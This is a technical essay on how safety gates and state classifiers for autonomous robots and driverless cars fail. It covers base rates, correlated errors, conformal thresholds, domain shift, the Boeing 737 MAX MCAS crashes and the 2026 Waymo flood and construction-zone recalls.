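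Because collisions are so rare, even a sensitive collision alarm with a low false-alarm rate is usually wrong when it sounds, and drivers come to dislike it (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997, *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*).

For an automatic gate, an alarm that is wrong 91% of the time can still be worth obeying. If *C*ₘ is 100 times *C*ₙ, the threshold is about 1%, and 9% is well above it. Restricting on such an alarm remains the better choice as long as a missed restriction costs more than about ten times as much as a needless one. The same classifier gives very different advice when the base rate changes:

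| Unsafe minutes | Share of alarms that are warranted | Cheaper response if *C*ₘ = 100*C*ₙ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% | Restrict |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | Restrict |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | Restrict |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.98% | Stay in full mode, by a hair |

Developers often train classifiers on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, because unsafe ones are otherwise scarce. On such a training set, an alarm from the classifier above would correctly indicate a 99% chance of danger. Elkan gives a formula for correcting that figure, which in its simplest form multiplies the odds of danger by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old ones. On the road, where the base-rate odds are 1 to 999, odds of 99 to 1 become 99 to 999, which is again 9%. The system could also raise the base rate when a storm is forecast, which would make the gate more cautious without changing the classifier.

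The correction assumes that only the frequency of danger has changed. If the floods in a new city look different from those in the training images, the classifier's 99% detection rate may no longer hold, and adjusting the base rate will not correct for this.

### Waiting for repeated readings

A gate can reduce false triggers by waiting for several alarms in a row. At 10 readings a second, a car takes 36,000 readings an hour. If each reading has an independent 1% chance of being a false alarm, a gate that reacts to single readings is triggered falsely about 360 times an hour. The chance of three false alarms in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. A gate that waits for three is therefore triggered falsely about 0.04 times an hour, or about once a day.

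In exchange, the gate reacts 0.2 seconds later, the time between the first and third readings. A car at 20 m/s covers 4 metres in that time. In the earlier visibility formula, the extra delay lowers the speed limit at 60 metres of visibility from 20 to 19.3 m/s, which seems a small reduction for the benefit.

*Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019) calls this method "delayed firing" and tunes the number of consecutive readings together with the probability threshold. A system that waits for more readings may be able to use a lower threshold, so a developer who sets one before the other can miss the best combination.

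### Errors that repeat

The calculation fails when errors are correlated. Suppose each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another, because whatever misled the classifier is still in view. Then 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81%, of readings complete a run of three false alarms, which is about 290 an hour instead of 0.04.

Whether errors repeat depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety case for an automated car's perception system, contrasts two reasons for misjudging an oncoming car's position. Errors due to rain may be independent from one camera frame to the next, so waiting for more frames helps. Waiting does almost nothing about errors due to the oncoming car's reflective paint, which continue in every frame.

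Waiting achieves less with real signals, as data from hospital monitors show. *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization* uses 94,575 hours of recordings from 3,430 patients to predict the number of alarms for low blood oxygen. With the alarm limit at 85%, doubling the delay from 20 to 40 seconds cuts the expected number by 44%, from 4.8 to 2.7 per patient per day. These counts include real drops in oxygen, which should outlast a longer delay. But *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023), a review, also reports modest gains when only false alarms are counted. In one intensive care unit, a 14-second delay removed half of them and a 19-second delay removed 67%.

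Longer waits also cause missed restrictions. *Output-Only Identification and Spectral Monitoring of Coupled Feedback Networks* (2026) tested a monitor that repeatedly checks 20 links in a simulated network for a change. At a threshold where a single check would have about a 1% chance of a false alarm, the monitor raised a false alarm in 90% of the runs without a change. Using a stricter threshold and requiring more consecutive alarms reduced that to 10%, but the strictest setting missed 18 of 40 real changes, while the loosest missed none.

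Missed detections also come in runs, and the length of a run can matter more than the average detection rate. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle to a red light, and made the vehicle ahead vanish from the car's perception at random intervals. Detecting the vehicle more often reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of the gaps had a much larger effect, and a car with poor average detection could avoid a collision if every gap was short. When a pedestrian crossed the road, however, frequent brief losses of tracking were dangerous because the software could not estimate the pedestrian's speed.

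Combining several sensors has the same weakness as repeating readings from one sensor, because their errors can be correlated. Two independent sensors that each miss 1% of hazards would both miss only 1 hazard in 10,000. But *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found correlated errors among neural networks and warns against assuming independence even when they use different data. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that software and calibration faults can corrupt the combined output of camera, lidar and radar. Developers therefore have to measure the joint error rate, because multiplying the separate rates will usually overstate the gate's safety.

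### Does a better confidence score help?

Many gates use a model's own uncertainty instead of a separate estimate of danger. In *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026) studied when this works. Their gate lets a robot act if an uncertainty score is below a threshold and otherwise defers to a fallback. They tested it on three datasets for recognising human activities.

| Dataset | Classes | Test samples | Model accuracy | Accuracy needed for useful scores |
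|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTEA | 20 | 1,954 | 46% | About 33% |
| EGO4D | 7 | 1,875 | 63.5% | About 58% |
| iAssist | 8 | 6,514 | 96.5% | About 70% |

The accuracies in the last column come from weaker models trained on 5% to 70% of the data. Below these accuracies, the scores ranked a model's errors only weakly, and the ranking varied between training runs. The minimum accuracy differs so much between datasets that a developer would have to measure it for each new task.

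Gaus and colleagues compared seven uncertainty scores. Four come from a single set of output probabilities: entropy (how evenly the model spreads its probability), the margin between the top two classes, the variation ratio and least confidence. Two come from running the model 30 times with parts of it randomly switched off, and the last comes from three separately trained models. They set the thresholds so that the system acted equally often under each score. On EGO4D, each score then led to the same decision as entropy, to act or defer, at least 97.8% of the time. The score that needed the least computation was therefore about as good as the one that needed the most.

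The choice of threshold mattered far more than the choice of uncertainty measure. Acting on only the most confident tenth of EGO4D predictions reduced the error rate from 36.5% to 19.9%, whereas replacing entropy with the margin changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. At an error rate of 19.9%, acting is worthwhile under the cost rule only if a mistake is less than about five times as bad as a deferral. A gate for tasks where mistakes are worse than that would need a better model, because a stricter threshold on this one would let the robot act on less than a tenth of its predictions.

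The researchers then simulated a robot that had to go left, right or straight on through a narrow passage. As they loosened the threshold, the collision rate rose from 0.072 to 0.352 and the average cost from 1.52 to 3.73. When they compared four scores, with the robot acting 40% of the time under each, the collision rates were nearly the same.

This simulation is a weak guide to real robots. It assigns each of the seven activities a direction using the remainder when its label number is divided by three, so the direction has nothing to do with the activity. Part of the contrast is also built in, because a robot that acts more often on a flawed model will collide more often, while the comparison of scores holds the amount of action fixed. The collision rates also depend on the fallback, and rose substantially when it drove straight on instead of waiting.

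*AutoAgent0* (2026) used a more realistic driving simulation to test six threshold settings for a verifier that accepts or rejects each planned manoeuvre. Over 34 routes, the best setting led to two collisions (0.059 per route) and the most lenient to six (0.176), while stricter settings left more routes unfinished. With so few collisions, the best setting could easily differ on another set of routes.

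Gaus and colleagues also tested the scores on damaged and unfamiliar inputs. After they removed half the frames from each clip, the scores still ranked errors about as well as before. Gating reduced the error rate on EGO4D from 38.8% to 11.5%, which is possible only if the gate deferred well over the 20% of clips it was set to defer. On GTEA, where the model was least accurate, gating brought no improvement.

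The uncertainty score did not reliably flag new activities. The team withheld a fifth of the classes from training and measured how often a clip from a new class received a higher uncertainty score than one from a familiar class. Against a chance level of 50%, the result was 49% on iAssist, 42% on GTEA and 35% on EGO4D, where the model was more confident about new activities than about familiar ones. The new activities probably resembled familiar ones closely enough for the model to assign them to the nearest match. When the withheld classes were EGO4D's rarest, the figure rose to 67%. A confidence gate may therefore stay open in an unfamiliar environment, where an ODD limit is most needed.

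### Thresholds with a guaranteed miss rate

Developers who lack a calibrated probability can instead set the largest acceptable share of missed restrictions and look for a threshold that guarantees the system stays within it. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) does this with conformal prediction, which ranks a new case against recorded ones. The method needs a safety score, such as the predicted distance to the nearest car, and a record of situations that turned out to be unsafe.

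With 39 unsafe examples and a limit of 5%, Luo and colleagues' algorithm raises an alarm unless the new situation scores as safer than all 39. A new unsafe situation is equally likely to take any of the 40 places in the ranking, so it ranks as safest, and triggers no alarm, 1 time in 40, or 2.5%. This holds for any score and any kind of model. About 30 unsafe examples are enough for a useful 5% limit, whereas the standard statistical bound they use for comparison needs about 600 at 95% confidence.

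The guarantee still holds with a poor score, but the gate becomes useless. In a test on robotic grasping, the original score gave a 5% miss rate and an 11% false alarm rate. With random numbers in its place, the miss rate stayed within its limit, but the false alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%.

Designers still have to choose the miss rate that the guarantee allows, by weighing how bad misses are against how bad false alarms are. In the grasping test, raising the limit from 5% to 10% reduced the false alarm rate from 11% to 4%. If one grasp in ten fails, the 5% limit is better only when a miss is more than about 13 times as bad as a false alarm. If one in 1,000 fails, a miss has to be more than about 1,400 times as bad.

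The guarantee is also an average, in three ways that matter to a gate:

- **Over conditions.** A 5% miss rate overall could be 2% in dry weather and 30% in rain, if rain is rare. Luo and colleagues leave guarantees for each condition to future work.
- **Over calibration sets.** A developer has only one set of examples. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) found that many individual thresholds exceeded the promised error rate, although their average met it.
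- **Over a fleet.** The limit applies to each unsafe situation separately. A hundred taxis in one storm may all miss the same kind of flood together.

Above all, the new situation must be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that it could have appeared anywhere among them. Because the threshold uses only unsafe examples, a change in how often danger occurs doesn't affect the guarantee, but a change in what danger looks like weakens it. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) adds the distance between the old and new distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the limit on missed alarms. If that distance is 0.3, a guaranteed limit of 7.5% rises to 37.5%. The actual miss rate may be much lower, but the developer can no longer rely on that. In Derner's tests, a conformal rule fitted on household tasks did about as well as CATWAY on new robots, even though its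 guarantee no longer applied there.

Developers can restore the guarantee if they know how the conditions have changed. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which extends the method from missed cases to other kinds of loss, weights each calibration example by how much more common it is in service than in the calibration data. If fog makes up 1% of the calibration data and 10% of the driving, each foggy example counts ten times. Large weights make the result depend heavily on a few examples, so the developer may need a larger calibration set, as *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes. When the change is unknown, a developer can watch for a rising error rate after deployment, but according to *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025), most guarantees for changing data hold only in the long run or in a relaxed form. If the calibration data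 contain no snow at all, the developer cannot use weighting to estimate how often the gate will miss a snow-covered road.

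## How does state classification fail, and which failures does the gate inherit?

A stricter threshold prevents missed restrictions only if the classifier's estimate of danger rises when the danger does. The estimate can fail to do so in at least eight ways. Better calibration and repeated readings fix few of them, so a developer has to know why a classifier errs as well as how often.

### States that fit no class

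Many classifiers have to choose from a fixed list. The weather classifier in Maghsoumi, Atia and Fallah (2026), in *Weather-Aware Domain Adaptation for Street-View Weather Recognition*, has five classes: clear, rain, snow, fog and sand. Its last step is a softmax, which converts the network's scores *z* into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

These probabilities add up to 1 whatever the image shows, so a state with no class of its own gets the permissions of whichever class it resembles. Suppose a camera films a flooded street under a blue sky, and the network gives "clear" a score of 4 and every other class a score of 0. The softmax turns this into a 93% probability of clear weather, and the gate permits full operation. Wildfire smoke has no class either, but the classifier would probably label it "fog", and the gate would then restrict the car, which is useful even though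 the label is wrong.

The usual remedy is to add an "unknown" state with the strictest permissions, but this requires a way to detect when that state applies. In *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles Through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring*, a master's thesis supervised at Volvo Cars, Chen and Wang (2025) measured how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. In a driving simulator, the object detector generally did worse as this distance grew. Unrelated pictures of animals stood out clearly, but they are an easy test. The uncertainty scores that Gaus and colleagues tested did no better than chance at detecting new activities that resembled familiar ones.

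The monitor that Spotorno and colleagues propose combines three signals: how badly the known models predict the measurements, how evenly the system spreads its weight among them, and how long the mismatch lasts. Engineers can set its threshold by fitting a curve to the largest recorded prediction errors, but Spotorno and colleagues warn that this does not guarantee a false-alarm rate. They consider a finite list of states sound only if a practical number of models covers the whole ODD, each within a stated error on data held back from training. If engineers keep adding models and gaps remain, they need a different design.

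### New cameras and new cities

A classifier can also fail on classes it was trained on. Maghsoumi and colleagues trained four neural networks on 9,105 weather photographs, most of them not taken from the street, and tested them on 1,886 street-view images. The table shows the percentage of images that one of the networks, ResNet-50, labelled correctly.

| Weather | Original collections | Street view | Street view after adaptation |
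|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 97.4 | 43.8 | 63.8 |
| Rain | 92.2 | 51.4 | 75.2 |
| Snow | 95.8 | 72.5 | 97.7 |
| Fog | 95.4 | 90.6 | 100.0 |
| Sand | 91.2 | 83.7 | 89.2 |
| Average of the classes | 94.4 | 68.4 | 85.2 |

A gate that permitted full operation only in clear weather would have restricted the car needlessly in 56% of the clear street scenes. The network also mislabelled almost half of the rain images. The accuracy figures do not separate rain images labelled "clear", which would cause missed restrictions, from those labelled "snow", which might do little harm.

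The last column shows the effect of adapting the network with unlabelled street images. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to identify which set an image came from, using the image features and the predicted weather. The classifier's feature extractor is trained to make this harder, so that rain produces similar features in both sets.

The method has three limits for a gate:

- **Clear weather.** ResNet-50 still mislabelled 36% of the clear scenes. Two of the other three networks became worse at recognising clear weather, each by about 14 percentage points. Adaptation made them better at recognising rain, at the price of more needless restrictions.
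- **Labels.** Maghsoumi and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on the labelled street images was highest. A developer who has no labels for a new city cannot do this, so the gain there may be smaller.
- **Confidence.** Part of the training rewards confident predictions on street images. This could weaken a gate that relies on low confidence as a warning.

Before opening a service, a developer can label a few hundred local images of each class, as in this test set. That is enough to estimate accuracy to within about five percentage points and would reveal drops of this size. But the developer can't collect local images of rare weather until it occurs.

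### Sensors degraded by what they measure

Fog scatters a lidar's laser pulses and reduces the contrast in a camera image. Radar copes with bad weather much better, though water and dust on its surface degrade it. A degraded sensor detects fewer objects, so its output can look the same as it would on an empty road. Drops on a lens can cause the opposite error by making a clear road look foggy.

A self-test may not detect that fog has degraded a sensor, because the sensor is not broken. For example, a check for electrical faults would pass a lidar that can detect nothing beyond 30 metres in fog. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* distinguishes ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, from ISO 21448, which covers the limits of equipment that is working as designed, including the effects of weather.

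An alternative is to check whether the sensor's output makes sense over time. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) tested such a monitor in 100 challenging scenarios. The perception network failed in 31 of them without any internal sign of error, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. It raised no false alarms in normal operation. In one case, a pedestrian the system had been tracking at close range vanished from its output while still in the field of view. This kind of check works only if the network has detected the pedestrian at least once, so it cannot help if fog hides someone from the start.

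Comparing a sensor with one of a different kind handles some of those cases. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* describes an earlier study that used radar as the reference for diagnosing faults in cameras and lidar. The study assumed the radar had no faults, but a gate cannot rely on that assumption when spray or mud covers all the sensors at once.

### Stand-ins for the hazard

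Developers often monitor a condition that is easy to measure instead of the one that causes harm. For example, rain rate often stands in for water on the road. In an invented example, a car drives for 1,000 hours, 100 of them in rain. Dangerous water covers the road for 20 hours: 14 during rain and 6 after it has stopped. A gate that restricts the car whenever it rains correctly restricts it for 14 hours, restricts it needlessly for 86 and misses 6. Raising the rain threshold may reduce the 86 needless hours, but no threshold can make the gate restrict the car during the 6 missed hours, because the rain reading is then zero.

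Maghsoumi and colleagues mention two such real conditions: wet pavement without rain, and snow that stays on the road after snowfall ends. A stand-in can also have the wrong relation to the hazard from the start, as in the rain monitor by Yu and colleagues, whose speed limit rose as the rain grew heavier.

The best remedy is to measure the hazard itself, which for a slippery road means the friction coefficient, but this is often difficult. Subramanian and Büker write in *ODD monitoring in Autonomous Vehicles* that camera systems usually sort roads into weather-related classes because engineers lack algorithms that estimate friction directly. A class such as "wet" covers a range of friction, from 0.348 to 0.41 for rain in the table from Yu and colleagues. A car at 20 m/s needs about 59 metres to stop at the lower value and 50 at the higher, so a gate that uses one "wet" class has to assume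 the lower value and will be too strict on most wet roads. Subramanian and Büker also list a strategy for handling misclassified roads as future work.

### Old readings

A classification describes conditions at the time of the sensor reading. Suppose a weather service updates its map every 10 minutes and needs 2 minutes to publish it. The information is between 2 and 12 minutes old, and a car at 20 m/s may have driven 14 km since the measurement. The gate will miss a restriction if conditions have worsened since then and impose a needless one if they have improved. Brief dust plumes and local fog banks may never appear on such a map.

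*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other machines that act in the physical world, recommends that developers specify the assumption that each monitored condition protects, the signal and its update rate, the rule for raising an alarm, the required response and its deadline, and who confirms or resolves the event. The framework also requires local protection that keeps working when a remote service fails.

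If a sensor's update rate is recorded, the gate can treat its readings as less reliable as they age. The fog gate did this when it lowered its last valid visibility value. A frozen sensor is harder to detect if it keeps sending the same value with a new time stamp. The gate can look for readings that never change, but steady fog also produces these, so the check needs a quantity that must change while the car moves, such as the individual pixel values of a camera image.

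### Errors that channels share

Correlated errors weaken redundancy, and even a small correlation matters. If two channels each miss a hazard with probability *p* and their errors have correlation ρ, both miss it with probability

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 1%, a correlation of 0.1 raises the rate of joint misses from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to about 50 in 10,000.

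Sensors with different hardware can still have correlated errors. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a car with radar and lidar that has a stationary object ahead of it. The algorithms for both sensors sometimes have difficulty separating still objects from the background, so both may miss the object at the same time. Using sensors that work on different physical principles reduces such common causes of error but cannot eliminate them.

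Programs written separately can also fail together. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote software to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. AI coding agents wrote the new programs in three programming languages, and 48 versions passed the entry test. Out of a million random inputs, 429 caused two or more versions to fail, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Two classifiers that different teams build from the same vague ODD could fail together for the same reason.

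Redundancy still reduced failures. A single version failed on 387 of the million inputs on average, and a majority vote of three failed on 131. But if the versions had failed independently at that average rate, a vote of three would have failed on fewer than one input in a million (3 × 0.000387² ≈ 0.00000045).

Correlated errors are a particular concern when a general-purpose AI model classifies the environment. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made matching errors more often, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend.

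Later tests also found strongly correlated errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. These models answered written questions, so the figures do not apply directly to a gate that uses camera images, but they show that using models from several companies is not enough to make their errors independent.

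The classifier can also share errors with the system it gates. Kim and colleagues measured a version of this problem by having one model grade others. The grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. Suppose a gate's classifier uses the same camera as the driving software. It misses 5% of unsafe states overall, but 60% of those in which the software also errs. The gate then blocks only 40% of the software's errors in unsafe states.

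A developer should therefore choose channels according to the conditions in which each one fails. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers instead of by the number of sensors. A second camera adds little in fog, for example. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) says developers must either verify that channels are independent or use a statistical model that allows for dependent errors. Both options need a lot of data. At a rate of 11 joint misses per 10,000 hazards, a developer who has recorded 1,000 hazards can expect to find only about one joint miss.

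If either channel can restrict the system on its own, the gate misses fewer dangers but responds to the false alarms of both. Two independent channels, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, would restrict the system needlessly about 2% of the time.

### Manipulated inputs

A classifier that misses only 1% of ordinary images offers little protection against an attacker who can find an image it gets wrong and present that image every time.

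*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which studies AI control of mobile phone networks, makes a formal version of this argument. If a monitor's errors are random and engineers know their rates, they can calculate an upper limit on the risk over a given period. But an attacker who falsifies the measurements can make two different courses of events produce identical readings. No error rate describes this, so the calculation no longer applies. If one course is safe and the other is not, the gate must permit both or restrict both, and it will be wrong in one of them.

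The gate needs another measurement to tell the two cases apart, as it does when deep and shallow water look alike to a camera, but here the measurement must be one that the attacker cannot change. Developers can rarely be sure that a source is safe from tampering, so they can also limit how much the system may do based on any single input. An attacker may also want to cause a needless restriction, as when an enemy uses jamming to keep an autonomous weapon from attacking.

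### Limits in the wrong place

The gate can permit an unsafe action even when the classifier identifies the state correctly. In the earlier notation, *c*(*o*) equals *s*, but the permitted set *A*(*s*) includes an action that is unsafe in *s*.

In the runway test by Dario and colleagues, the domain and out-of-distribution monitors each did little better than random rejection, and combining them barely helped. The detector made errors on 20.2% of all images and on 19.5% of those that passed both monitors. The two monitors also rejected correct results on 27.5% of all images. Tightening the same limits would probably have rejected more correct results without preventing many errors.

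*Taming Silent Failures* reports that its monitor followed its specified rules but missed a failure because those rules did not cover what happened.

More accurate classification cannot fix a limit based on conditions that don't predict the system's errors. Developers have to record the errors and the conditions in which they occurred, then redraw the limit around the conditions that predict them. This works only after enough errors have occurred in testing or service, and the rarest dangerous conditions will provide the fewest examples.

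### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX was a fixed rule in the flight-control software, not AI, but its condition worked like a state classifier. If the pilots were flying manually with the flaps up and the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down.

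The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. When Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta on October 29, 2018, MCAS was using the left sensor, which read about 21° higher than the right. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian investigation, traced the error to an earlier repair that had left the sensor miscalibrated. An engineer had fitted the sensor the day before the crash, and investigators could not establish that the installation test had been done properly.

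| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 06:20:35 | As the nose lifts, a false stall warning starts to shake the captain's control column |
| 06:20:44 | The first officer reports that the airspeed displays disagree |
| 06:22:33 | The flaps are up, and the software pushes the nose down for about 10 seconds |
| 06:22:41 | The captain orders the flaps out again |
| 06:25:27 | The flaps are up again, and MCAS activates; by 06:30:38 it has done so 21 times, and the crew has countered each activation |
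| 06:30:48 | The captain asks the first officer to take over |
| 06:31:00 | The software pushes the nose down for 8 seconds, and the first officer does not correct it enough |

The force on the control column reached 103 pounds (46 kg), and the aircraft kept descending. All 189 people on board died, according to Australia's transport safety bureau, the ATSB. This permission error was a missed restriction, because the software could move the stabiliser when the true angle of attack did not warrant it.

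MCAS kept activating because the pilots' corrections reset it. Each time they used the electric trim switch to raise the nose, MCAS could act again five seconds later if the reading was still high. A single activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5°, and its physical nose-down limit was 4.2°, so two activations without correction could reach the limit.

The crew was the fallback, but the faulty sensor also set off the stall warning and distorted the captain's airspeed and altitude displays. Boeing had intended every aircraft to show an alert when the two sensors disagreed, but a software error disabled the alert on aircraft without an optional display, including this one. The manuals did not mention MCAS. KNKT also lists weaknesses in maintenance, crew coordination and manual flying among the contributing factors.

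Boeing set a limit in the wrong place before the aircraft entered service. It rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", one step below "hazardous", because it assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds. In the simulator, its test pilots faced a stabiliser movement of 0.6°, the limit at high speed, but not the 2.5° that the final design allowed at low speed. The tests also did not include a false sensor reading. A "major" rating allowed one failure in 100,000 flight hours, which a single sensor could meet. A "hazardous" rating would have required fewer than one failure in 10 million hours, which generally means using two sensors.

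The pilots' actual responses were slower. At the second activation, the captain took eight seconds to apply electric trim. The aircraft's previous flight had the same fault, and its crew needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem before they switched off the electric trim and landed safely.

A second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed on March 10, 2019, after a similar sensor error. The two crashes killed 346 people, as Aerospace Manufacturing and Design reported. According to the FAA's *737 RTS Summary* (2022), the US aviation regulator's account of its review, Boeing made three main changes to MCAS:

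1. The software compares the two sensors and does not use their readings for MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5°.
2. MCAS can activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes high. It can activate again only after the angle has returned to a low value.
3. MCAS stops moving the stabiliser while the pilots still have enough control to raise the nose with the column alone.

The first change would have blocked MCAS on Flight 610, but it cannot detect two sensors that are wrong by the same amount. When the sensors disagree, the software cannot determine which one is right, so it has to switch MCAS off. That could be a needless restriction if the angle of attack really is high, but it should do little harm because the FAA says the aircraft does not normally fly in the conditions for which Boeing added MCAS. The other two changes limit the harm from any wrong classification, including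 one that the sensor comparison misses.

### The resulting errors of permission

| Failure | Error of permission | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| State that fits no class | Both | Missed if the nearest class is permissive, needless if it is strict |
| Conditions unlike the training data | Both | The classifier labels rain as clear weather, or clear weather as rain |
| Sensor degraded by what it measures | Both | Fog hides objects and the road looks empty, or drops on a lens look like fog |
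| Stand-in for the hazard | Both | Water remains after the rain stops, or rain falls on a road that drains well |
| Old reading | Both | Missed if conditions have worsened, needless if they have improved |
| Error shared by several channels | Both | All channels miss the same danger, or all raise the same false alarm |
| Manipulated input | Both | The attacker chooses which error to cause |
| Limit in the wrong place | Missed restriction | The classifier is right, but the gate permits too much in that state |

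## Why did driverless taxis enter flooded and closed roads?

On April 20, 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi in San Antonio detected "potentially untraversable flood water" on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down, and drove into it. Waymo gave this account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the type of report that manufacturers send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, when they recall a product.

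Waymo filed a second recall in June, after its cars entered freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Some had not recognised that the road was closed. Neither recall required a visit to a garage, because Waymo owns every car involved and could change the software or restrict where the cars drove.

### The response to detected water

The San Antonio car's sensors detected the water and its classifier put the water in roughly the right class, but the response attached to that class was wrong. Waymo describes the defect the same way, saying that on higher-speed roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a lane that may be impassable.

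Slowing down helps in fog because it shortens the stopping distance. It helps much less in deep water, where even a slow car can lose contact with the road. Under the cost rule described earlier, a gate should skip a restricted mode that prevents little of the harm and go straight to stopping.

The class "potentially untraversable" may also have been too broad, because it covers both a deep puddle, which a car can cross slowly, and a current that can carry the car away. Waymo did not report the probability the system assigned to the water being impassable, so the threshold for stopping may have been too high, or the system may have had no rule for stopping on such a road.

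A stricter response can stop a car from driving through water that is safe to cross. In early May, a Waymo blocked traffic on North Lamar in Austin, apparently because of water on the road. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reports that, according to witnesses, human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble. If the water in the Waymo's lane was equally shallow, the restriction was needless.

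### Limits on weather and place

On the day of the San Antonio flood, Waymo narrowed what it calls the "approved scope of operation" of its driving system. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where the flood risk was high. All 3,791 vehicles covered by the recall received this interim remedy the same day.

The company had changed where its cars could drive, but the report lists no change to what a car does when it detects water. If a road flooded in an area the weather controls had left open, a car might still slow down and drive into the water.

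A month later, during heavy rain in Atlanta on May 20, a journalist's Waymo repeatedly tried to get through flooded streets and then left her stranded, AccuWeather reported. Videos showed at least one other car stalled on North Avenue with water almost up to its headlights. The new limits had not kept these cars off the flooded streets. Without an account of what the cars detected, it is impossible to say whether they also repeated the San Antonio error.

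Waymo then paused its service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin, partly because of these incidents and partly because forecasters expected more heavy rain. Pausing service across a whole city keeps the cars out of floodwater even if they cannot judge its depth, but it stops trips on dry streets too.

Waymo began its November pause in the Bay Area before any flood. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) attributes the pause to storm forecasts, public safety advisories and king tides, which are the highest tides of the year and can flood coastal roads even in dry weather. City officials had also asked residents to avoid nonessential travel, so Waymo relied partly on other people's judgement of the danger.

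Waymo does not appear to have filed a final remedy for the flood defect by early December 2026. NHTSA required an amended report describing one in its letter of May 11, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). Waymo has said it is working on software safeguards, and it may have introduced some without reporting them as the remedy. The only remedy on file is still a limit on when and where the cars drive.

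### Closed ramps and coned-off lanes

The construction-zone recall has a longer history. Waymo described the events up to June in the amended version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The later incident counts come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), which draws on the documents for another recall.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
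| April 11 | A Waymo drives past ramp-closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone in Phoenix |
| April 19 | The same thing happens five more times |
| From April 20 | A Waymo safety committee reviews the events and restricts freeway driving until mitigations are in place |
| May 18 | Seven cars drive between cones into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area |
| May 19 | The committee restricts freeway driving again |
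| June 8 | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| June 16 | Waymo begins to update their software |
| June 25 | Waymo begins to resume freeway operations |
| June 29 | All vehicles capable of driverless operation have the new software |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight incidents in closed freeway lanes |
| November 9 | Three more |
| November 11 | California bars driverless Waymos from its freeways |

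According to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026), Waymo announced on July 30 that freeway service was resuming, first in Phoenix. The earlier June date in the filing may refer to driving without paying passengers, but Waymo does not explain the difference.

In Phoenix, the cars "did not recognize" the signs, which could mean that the cameras missed them or that the classifier misread them. Either way, the driving software treated closed ramps as open. Road authorities had planned these closures in advance, so Waymo could also have removed the ramps from the cars' maps. The cars would then have avoided the ramps even if they did not recognize the signs.

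Waymo says that in the May events the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The report does not identify which cause applied to each of the seven cars. Failing to recognise the zone is the same failure as in Phoenix, but a car that gave too much priority to other hazards may have recognised the cones and driven between them anyway.

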